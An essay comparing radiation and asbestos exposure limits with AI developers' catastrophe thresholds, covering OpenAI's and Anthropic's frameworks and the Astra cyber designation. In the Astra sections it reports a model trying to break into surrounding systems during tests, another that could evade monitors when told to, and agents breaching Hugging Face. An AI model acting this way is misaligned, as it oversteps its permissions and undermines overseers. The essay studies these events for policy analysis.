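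Brenner and colleagues give a physical argument for the straight line. It starts from a dose of about 10 milligrays (10 mSv for X-rays), at which they believe the evidence already shows some extra cancer. At that dose, one electron track, or at most a few that are far apart, crosses the nucleus of a typical cell, so tracks are unlikely to combine to cause damage. At a tenth of that dose, a tenth as many cells are hit, but each hit cell suffers the same kind of damage. It should then have the same chance of becoming cancerous, so the total risk should also fall to a tenth.

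The weakest part of this argument is its starting point, the evidence at 10 milligrays. That evidence comes mostly from children whose mothers had X-rays during pregnancy, and an embryo may be more sensitive than an adult. The argument also assumes that each cell acts alone. If damaged cells affect their neighbours, the risk at lower doses could be higher or lower than a straight line predicts.

Brenner and colleagues accept that several curves would fit the high-dose data equally well. At low doses, the risk might be lower than LNT predicts, or disappear below a threshold. It might also be higher, so LNT is not necessarily a cautious assumption. The risk could be higher if a small minority of people were extremely sensitive to radiation, because low doses would be enough to give many of them cancer.

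### The nuclear workers

Radiation workers are the obvious group for testing the line, because they receive small doses over many years and wear badges that record them. Early results were confusing. Brenner and colleagues describe a Canadian study that found a significant excess of solid cancers at an average dose of 6.5 mSv, while a British study and a pooled study of three countries found none at higher average doses of 30 and 40 mSv.

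The largest study of this kind is INWORKS, which combines records from France, Britain and the United States. Richardson and colleagues published its main results on solid cancer in the *BMJ* in 2023. They followed 309,932 workers, of whom 103,553 had died, including 28,089 from solid cancers. They compared workers who had received different doses because nuclear workers are generally healthier than the general population, so a comparison with national death rates could have hidden an effect.

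The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 percent per gray (1,000 milligrays), with a 90 percent confidence interval of 27 to 77 percent. If risk rises in proportion to dose, that means an increase of about 5 percent at 100 milligrays. Among workers with total doses below 100 milligrays, the estimate was 112 percent per gray, with a much wider interval of 45 to 180 percent. The researchers found no sign that slow exposure was less harmful than the sudden exposure of the bomb survivors.

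INWORKS had no individual smoking records for most workers. As an indirect check, the researchers left out lung cancer and cancer of the lining of the lung, which smoking and asbestos would have affected most, and the estimate changed only modestly. Errors in the early dose records remain a possible problem. The study makes a threshold near 100 milligrays look unlikely, at least for solid cancers as a whole. It cannot show what happens at 1 milligray, where the same slope would raise the death rate by only about 0.05%.

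### Arguments against the straight line

Most studies of people who slowly received less than 100 mSv are too small to detect the harm that LNT predicts. Critics often point out that studies have not found harm at low doses. A July 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory, described in Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), concluded that studies had generally shown no statistically significant harm below 100 mSv when people received the dose slowly. INWORKS is an important exception. Null results from such small studies are consistent with a threshold but are poor evidence for one.

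The same difficulty affects studies of places with high natural radiation. In Kerala, in southern India, Nair and colleagues followed about 70,000 people living on or near radioactive sands and reported in 2009 that cancer did not increase with dose. They estimated a 13 percent fall per gray, but the 95 percent interval ran from a 58 percent fall to a 46 percent rise. A good part of the INWORKS interval lies inside that range.

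The dial painters and other people with radium in their bodies are better evidence for a threshold. In a 1994 review, Robert Rowland counted 64 bone sarcomas among 264 people whose bones had received more than 10 grays, and none among 2,119 people below that dose. These counts are hard to reconcile with a bone sarcoma risk that rises in a straight line with dose. But radium emits alpha particles, which damage tissue differently from X-rays, and the doses were very high. Brenner and colleagues note that different cancers may have differently shaped dose-response curves, so a threshold for bone sarcoma would not establish one for breast cancer or leukaemia.

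Another objection is that cells repair damaged DNA, and in some experiments a small dose of radiation makes them more resistant to a larger one soon afterwards. However, the resistance lasts only 4 to 48 hours in the available data, and no evidence suggests that it completely removes the effect of later doses. Repair would create a threshold only if it worked perfectly at low doses. Some critics go further and argue that low doses are good for people, an idea called hormesis. In 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected three petitions based on this idea because it found no compelling evidence for it.

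The best evidence supports a nearly linear relationship between radiation dose and cancer risk down to several tens of millisieverts. Below that, linearity is unproven, and the case for it depends mostly on the physics of how radiation affects single cells.

### Questions that science cannot answer

This problem led Alvin Weinberg to introduce the term "trans-science" in a 1972 essay. He estimated there that testing the effect of a 150-millirem (1.5 mSv) dose on mice would take about 8 billion animals, or 195 million if 60 percent confidence were enough.

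Weinberg put other questions in the same category, such as the probability of a very rare reactor accident. He thought scientists had a duty to say where their science ended, and that beyond this point the public had as much right as the experts to take part in the decision. On this view, a scientist goes beyond what they know by saying either that 1 mSv is harmless or that it kills.

The boundary can move, though. When Weinberg wrote, researchers had no study of workers comparable to INWORKS. A laboratory test that could identify tumours caused by radiation would move it much further, because researchers could then exclude the background cancers, reducing b in the formula almost to zero. Morton and colleagues looked for a distinctive mark of radiation in thyroid tumours from people exposed as children to fallout from the Chernobyl accident. In 2021, they reported that certain kinds of DNA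 breakage were more common at higher doses, but they found no mark unique to radiation.

### The American review of 2025 and 2026

Regulators have to set limits without waiting for an answer. In 1991 the NRC adopted LNT as a matter of policy, while saying that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. It set the yearly limit for workers at 5 rem (50 mSv), so that their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent expert body, had recommended an average of 20 mSv a year, and no count of cancers has shown which limit is better.

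LNT also led to a second rule, known as "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Because LNT assumes that every dose carries some risk, operators should reduce doses where they reasonably can, even when they are already under the limit.

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the order's claim that they "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". The order also told the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, below which an operator would need no further precautions.

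The NRC answered in July 2026 with a proposed rule that would keep the linear model, because it found too little evidence to refute the model and no alternative ready for use in regulation. It also rejected determinate limits for cancer. A 2020 analysis it cited concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem (10 mSv), well below the annual limit for workers. So even if critics are right that a threshold exists, it might not justify raising that limit.

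But the NRC proposed to drop ALARA. It argued that "reasonably achievable" had come to mean "as low as possible", which cost operators money without making anyone noticeably safer. It would instead require specific precautions at specific doses. For example, employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem. The general dose limits would stay the same, although the NRC could allow higher public doses case by case.

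WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compared ALARA to a rule telling motorists to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road that already has a speed limit. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that monitors nuclear safety, replied that without ALARA companies would lose an incentive to keep protecting people as they do now. The industry says it will keep doses down. The Department of Energy has already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees.

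The NRC based its case on costs and on how inspectors and companies have applied the rule. It did not claim that new health studies had shown low doses to be safer. In 2021 it had defended ALARA against much the same complaint, arguing that the rule required only reasonable efforts. The savings it could measure are fairly small, estimated at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, though it said it could not put a figure on some of the benefits.

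The new scheme still relies on LNT, though less obviously. The proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable amount to spend on reducing exposure. (One person-rem is a dose of 1 rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten.) With the BEIR VII slope, one person-rem causes about 0.001 cancers, so preventing one cancer would cost $5.2 million. If doses below some threshold cause no cancer, the same money might prevent none. If the true slope is twice as steep, each cancer prevented would cost half as much.

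Public comments closed on 31 August 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the NRC's rulemaking, lists 17 February 2027 as the final rule's publication date.

Without feedback on outcomes, a limit can stay too strict as well as too lax. The Idaho researchers want to raise the yearly limit for the public from 1 mSv to 5. Suppose a million people received the additional 4 mSv for one year, which is far more than people near nuclear plants receive now. LNT predicts 400 extra cancers over their lifetimes, but the 420,000 cancers expected anyway would vary by several hundred through chance. The cancer statistics would therefore look much the same whether or not the prediction is right. If it is right, the higher limit would cause 400 cancers. If there is instead a threshold above 5 mSv, the present limit imposes costs without preventing any cancers.

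## What do AI developers' catastrophe thresholds rest on?

AI developers have no past catastrophes to count, so they start by describing how one might happen. They then work out what an AI model would have to be able to do for that to happen, test for that ability, and add safeguards if a model has it. Test results support part of this reasoning. Much of the rest is expert judgement, including the final decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

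### The thresholds in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent "severe harm", which the company defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
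| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
| AI self-improvement | Amounts to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

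For a Critical model, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. The company also has a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. However, it does not appear to have published a revised framework.

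Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. The first described catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, much the same scale as OpenAI uses. One current threshold concerns help with producing new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic revised its wording in May 2026. Another concerns AI research. In version 3.0, a model reached this threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either progress itself or researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress, so Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress.

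Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the first level for biological and similar weapons if the help it gives people with low or moderate resources leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends on both the model's capabilities and the likelihood of an attack, so testing the model alone cannot show whether it has reached this level.

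### From an imagined disaster to a required safeguard

OpenAI gives an area its closest scrutiny only if the danger meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the model's ability to the harm, and the ability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

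These criteria identify dangers for which outcome data are missing or come too late. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it may need safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

The scenarios come from OpenAI's researchers and outside experts. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for OpenAI's flagship model, the company has written three detailed biology scenarios for its High threshold and is developing four for Critical, with help from a workshop of 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders. It keeps the details private because they could help an attacker. It has shown the High scenarios to selected outsiders, but the public cannot check whether the scenarios are realistic or whether the experts overlooked an easier way to attack.

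OpenAI must then decide which ability would make the scenario possible. For example, it assumes that somebody trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with problems at several steps, so it is less worried about one harmful answer getting past a single layer of its defences. This assumption is plausible, since laboratory work often goes wrong in ways that general instructions do not cover. But OpenAI calls it a hypothesis and has no past attacks to test it against.

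Capability is also only one part of risk. How often a catastrophe happens depends on how many people attempt one, how much the model improves their chances, and how well the safeguards work. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of carrying out a successful attack from 1 percent to 5 percent. If ten groups try each year, the model adds 0.4 successful attacks a year. If one group tries every 50 years, it adds 0.0008 a year, 500 times fewer, even though the model's capability is the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies using capability in place of risk as a weakness of current practice. The practice is understandable, because developers can test a model before release but cannot count in advance the people who would misuse it.

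Testing is the part of the process with the most data. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and sets an "indicative threshold" for each test, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. Astra's results in biology show where some of these thresholds come from.

| Test | Threshold tested | Basis for the cut-off | Cut-off | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
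| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | High | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% |
| Predicting whether modified viral shells assemble | Critical | Advice from internal and external experts | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | Critical | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which bat coronaviruses enter cells | Critical | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.75 | 0.42 |
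| Predicting the evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | Critical | Statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 9.40 | 13.13 |

OpenAI measured the models' scores and, for the laboratory procedures, how well human experts did. Its choice of the 80th percentile over the 50th or the 95th was a judgement. For most of the Critical tests, the cut-off is largely an opinion about what score would be worrying. OpenAI says that setting cut-offs is difficult and that it expects to change them. It is also unclear whether a model that scores highly on these tests would help a real attacker.

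Even when a model scores above the cut-off, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, still considers all the evidence and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. The group can ask for more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

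If the model has reached a threshold, OpenAI selects safeguards and measures how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group then assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leadership whether the model is "safe enough to deploy" (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework's main text doesn't define that standard with a probability.

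OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm when an attacker can use another. But this means a model could go from unacceptable to acceptable without becoming any less capable.

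### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity

A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Hardened systems are those with extra protection against attack. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

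OpenAI was concerned that a single attacker could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. For Astra, it considered three disasters: an attacker developing an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attacker disrupting industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". Those consequences could fall well short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort that each disaster requires. This gives some indication of how much easier an attack becomes, but doesn't estimate how likely one is.

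Some outsiders thought the threshold was too demanding. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote in April 2025 that it sounded "extremely high", while the High threshold for cybersecurity sounded "pretty vague". He was still fairly relaxed about misuse of models that a company runs on its own servers, because he thought small-scale misuse would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. If so, companies could learn from early harm in time to prevent greater harm. This argument is more convincing for criminals who gradually become more ambitious than for a self-spreading exploit, whose first use might do most of the damage.

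Less than a year and a half later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent.

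The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. But it continued some training and testing of Astra under the new controls. Whether this broke the rule depends on whether those controls met a Critical standard, which the 2025 framework had not defined. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the framework provided. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

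*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. But OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different published flaw from memory. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

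The strongest evidence came from laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and standard tools, but no hints. It broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, although the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

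Irregular, an outside security company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether Astra met the definition therefore depends partly on the words "many" and "hardened". If an official browser release with its normal protections counts as hardened, the evidence that Astra qualifies is strong. If only Irregular's fully hardened targets count, the published results do not show that it does. OpenAI chose the interpretation that required stronger safeguards.

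OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation. In tests, Astra had refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When given a very hard or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Because a refusal rate does not translate directly into a probability of severe harm, OpenAI had to weigh all these results to conclude that the remaining risk was acceptable.

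Astra's designation rests on laboratory attacks that could have failed. If they had, OpenAI would have had good reason to keep Astra at High. But the tests showed only which side of the threshold Astra was on, and could not show whether OpenAI had set the threshold in the right place.

The Critical threshold would be too high if a model below it could already enable severe harm. The clearest proof would be an attacker using a model rated High to cause one of OpenAI's three disasters. Evidence would be easier to get from a trial in which people with modest skills used such a model to shut down a full-scale replica of a power company's control system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had not rated Critical broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This is some evidence that the threshold is too high, although the damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe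 harm.

The Critical threshold would be too low if models above it added little to what attackers could already do. Testing this directly would require letting attackers use a Critical model freely for years and seeing whether serious attacks increased. OpenAI's safeguards are meant to prevent that access. If another developer released an equally capable model without safeguards, the results would provide some evidence. But defenders would use the same model to find and repair flaws, so a few years without an increase in serious attacks would not prove that the threshold was too low.

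A threshold that is too low also causes problems. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. OpenAI can count those interruptions but has no comparable count of the attacks the safeguards prevent.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Under the "if-then" commitments in Anthropic's original policy, the company had to apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain threshold. Anthropic defined the early sets of safeguards in detail but deliberately left the later ones mostly undefined until it knew more about the models they would apply to. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act.

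In February 2026, in the post announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly approached some of the thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them. Its models did well on most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but those results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

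The same thing happened with AI research. Earlier that month, Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the relevant threshold, but admitted that such decisions were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, even though the policy required one only for models above the threshold.

Anthropic gave two other reasons for the rewrite: the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some safeguards for very capable models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

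The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it describes as public targets, not "hard commitments". Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on the overall risk from its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

The thresholds' ambiguity explains well why they failed to persuade anyone else. It is a weaker reason for loosening the commitments, because a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could assume that it is. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied its stricter safeguards and considered the burden reasonable. The case for rewriting the policy therefore depends mainly on the claim that the next set of safeguards would be too difficult for one company. Anthropic argues that it could have defined those safeguards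 so loosely that compliance was easy, and that openly restructuring the policy was more honest. That is a fair point, but Anthropic still relaxed its commitments before a model had tested the most demanding ones.

### The defence that early thresholds are provisional

Both companies always described their thresholds as temporary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called itself a "living document", and OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had created the framework as a planning guide, well before models approached these thresholds. Nobody could have specified in 2023 exactly which protections a model like Astra would need, but a rough threshold still gave the company a point at which to stop and investigate. Astra's threshold led OpenAI to tighten security more than three weeks before the company was sure that the model had reached Critical.

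It is harder to show that a threshold is cautious when nobody knows where the danger begins. The committee that set the radium limit in 1941 could choose a level well below any known to have injured someone. Anthropic's first policy included a comparable margin, intended to make sure that tests would give warning before a model became dangerous, even if its scale grew sixfold. In 2024 the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that it could not predict such margins with confidence using its methods. It relied on rough predictions and judged the risk to be minimal.

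A provisional threshold also needs something to correct it. Anthropic has changed its thresholds because readers found the wording unclear, because it reconsidered how an attack might happen, and because tests proved inconclusive. OpenAI decided to revise its framework after the Hugging Face breach and the early results from Astra. Asbestos limits took decades to correct, and these sources of correction have worked much faster. But most of them concern whether a company can apply its threshold, and only the breach involved harm outside the laboratory.

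OpenAI has since proposed another kind of threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which the industry could raise as confidence in safety methods grows. The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Perplexity is easier to quantify than an ability to attack "many hardened" systems. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. A perplexity score is also less directly related to any particular disaster than a test in which a model breaks into a browser.

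## Does the comparison with asbestos and radiation hold?

The comparison rests on a short argument:

1. When a safety rule lacks outcome feedback, exposure to the hazard can keep growing while the rule appears to work.
2. Frontier safety frameworks lack outcome feedback on the catastrophes they address.
3. Therefore the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the frameworks' thresholds are right.

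The two premises are mostly true, and the conclusion follows from them. The conclusion concerns only how much an absence of observed harm can prove, so even someone who thinks AI will never cause a catastrophe could accept it. It does not imply that AI is as dangerous as asbestos, or that developers' other evidence is as poor as the evidence behind the early dust limits.

### Testing the premises

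The first premise is only that exposure can grow in this way, so one clear example is enough. Asbestos is one because its use kept growing while the small number of recorded deaths made the British rules look better than they were. Radiation is a weaker example because nobody knows whether the present limits are too lax.

A good safety record can also be misleading when the harm is sudden. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986. They think the successful flights contributed to the neglect of safety warnings.

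None of these examples shows how often something with no recorded harm turns out to be dangerous. Asbestos and Challenger are famous because they ended badly, and people rarely write histories of substances that turned out to be harmless.

The second premise is true of catastrophes but less true of smaller harms, since OpenAI revised its framework partly because of the Hugging Face breach. Developers can use such incidents to correct a threshold in time only if smaller attacks come before a catastrophic one.

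### How the three hazards differ

| | Asbestos | Low-dose radiation | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone observed the harm? | Yes | Yes at high doses, but not at the yearly public limit | No |
| Delay before harm appears | 7 to 40 years, depending on the disease | 2 years or more for leukaemia, 10 or more for solid cancers | Unknown, but possibly very short |
| Heavily exposed groups | Textile and insulation workers | Atomic bomb survivors | None |
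| Does the hazard stay the same? | Yes | Yes | No, because models keep changing |
| Growth in use | World output doubled about every 11 years from 1910 to 1970 | Varies by source; the US aims to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050 | Hundreds of millions of users within three years of ChatGPT's release |
| Can anyone halt the harm once it appears? | Only slowly, since past exposure goes on killing for decades | Future doses can stop, but the risk from past doses remains | A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but cannot recall published copies |

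The most important difference is that AI developers have no heavily exposed group to study. Estimates of the risk from low-dose radiation may be wrong, but they start from cancers counted among the atomic bomb survivors. The closest equivalent for AI is probably a test of a model with its safeguards removed, which measures what the model can do under the worst conditions. The test does not measure how many people would use that ability or how many would die as a result.

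AI catastrophe thresholds are harder to justify than radiation limits because nobody has measured a data point from which to extrapolate them. Regulators extrapolate radiation limits from harm measured at higher doses, and critics can dispute the shape of the line between those doses and zero.

Asbestos fibres also do not change between studies. The deaths Selikoff counted among insulation workers in 1962 are still relevant to somebody who inhales the same kind of dust today. But a small change to an AI model can significantly alter its safety, as the 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* acknowledges in discussing the limits of its own comparison. If a study of real-world harm takes two years and a developer releases a new model every four months, the results will describe a model six releases old.

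Asbestos companies could dismiss old deaths as the result of dustier conditions. An AI developer would have better reason to dismiss an old study, because the hazard would have changed as well as the exposure. The new model might have stronger safeguards, but it might also be much more capable, so the developer would have no more reason to rely on a reassuring study of the old model than on an alarming one.

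After a ban on asbestos, many people still die from past exposure. An AI catastrophe may be sudden, in which case removing the hazard beforehand need not leave such delayed deaths. If a developer withdraws a dangerous model before anyone uses it in an attack, that attack may never happen.

But suddenness also means that far more people could die before anyone learns whether a threshold was safe. Doll needed only 11 lung cancer deaths to show that asbestos workers were at risk, whereas the first evidence about an AI threshold could be thousands of deaths. Withdrawing the model might not stop an attack already under way, such as an exploit that spreads by itself.

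Growth in use is the hardest factor to compare. Each extra tonne of asbestos exposed more people to dust, but most people who use a chatbot have no wish to attack anyone. The risk of deliberate misuse therefore depends much more on the number of would-be attackers and the model's ability to help them than on the total number of users.

### Slow harms from AI in wide use

AI most resembles asbestos in its gradual harms, which the catastrophe thresholds mostly do not cover. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, compared machine learning with asbestos in an article on health care from the Berkman Klein Center (2019). He worried that it was "all over the place" although nobody had knowingly installed it, and that any bad effects might emerge when it was too late to remove. In The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023), he gave the example of an airline's online chat in which he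 could not tell how much of the agent was human. He called himself an optimist and stressed that AI, like asbestos, was extremely useful. His concern about removing a widespread technology is different from the concern that a terrorist could use a model to build a weapon.

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* makes a similar comparison with PFAS, long-lasting synthetic chemicals found in raincoats, food packaging and other products. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont found that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed this and later evidence of harm, and public research took decades to catch up. The essay's example of a slow AI harm is a program that consistently ranks some job applicants lower than others. An applicant who does not get an interview cannot tell whether the program was responsible.

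An invented example shows how such a harm could stay hidden. Suppose the program cuts one group's chance of an interview from 10 percent to 9 percent, although its members are as well qualified as other applicants. If the group sends a million applications, it loses 10,000 interviews. To detect the difference by the standard used earlier for radiation (z = 3), a researcher would need records for about 15,500 applicants from the group and as many from outside it. No single applicant has those records, but a large employer or the company that sells the program might.

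A researcher with access could find the answer even faster by submitting the same CV thousands of times and changing only the applicant's name. Nobody could run an equivalent experiment that exposed people to asbestos or X-rays. Some slow AI harms should therefore be much easier to measure than low-dose cancers, if the people who control the systems allow such tests.

Access was also a problem with asbestos, because employers held the records and some companies withheld findings. Casper and colleagues describe a smaller case from February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. AI developers now publish long safety reports, which asbestos companies did not, but the developers still largely decide what the reports include.

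Legal duties to report would help only if they covered the right events. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the European duty has important limitations, and that the Hugging Face breach shows why regulators should interpret it broadly. To illustrate the risks of underreporting, it also cites incidents in May and June 2026 involving the software service RubyGems and an Australian government health portal. At a public discussion of the recent failures, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory reporting and powers to investigate, because companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient".

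### Should anyone act before the harm appears?

In 2024, several members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, partly because there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said that AI rules must be based on "empirical evidence and science".

Casper and colleagues reply that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation before, in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it does little to show that a particular danger is real, since a company can ask for more evidence and be right. Tobacco is also a weak precedent for AI catastrophe, because researchers had already linked smoking to many deaths when the companies asked for more proof. The ozone layer is a closer precedent, because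 scientists predicted damage to it before anyone had detected any, and their prediction prompted people to look for it.

More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules from "process" rules. Substantive rules restrict what developers may do with a system, for instance by forbidding a release. Process rules govern how developers do it, such as by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence and require little more than paperwork from companies.

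Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent critics of acting on predicted catastrophes. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) defines a speculative risk as one where nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but further research might settle it. They include catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, with disastrous results. They also argue that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can predict car crashes from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe has neither similar past events nor a precise model.

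Their definition of speculative risk covers more than they probably intend. The true cancer risk from 1 millisievert of radiation could also be zero, yet governments regulate it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that radiation regulators start from measured harm at higher doses. That distinction is fair, but it depends on how well a risk connects to something measured, rather than on whether the risk could be zero. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also objects to treating speculative risks as a low priority.

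Narayanan and Kapoor's practical objections are stronger. They think a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs a stronger justification than a response to proven harm does. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, fearing it would help criminals, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

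They also argue that restricting the most capable models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind. They would rather strengthen defences that work against any attacker, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These defences would help, but a few months could still be valuable if defenders used the time to repair the flaws that a new model can find.

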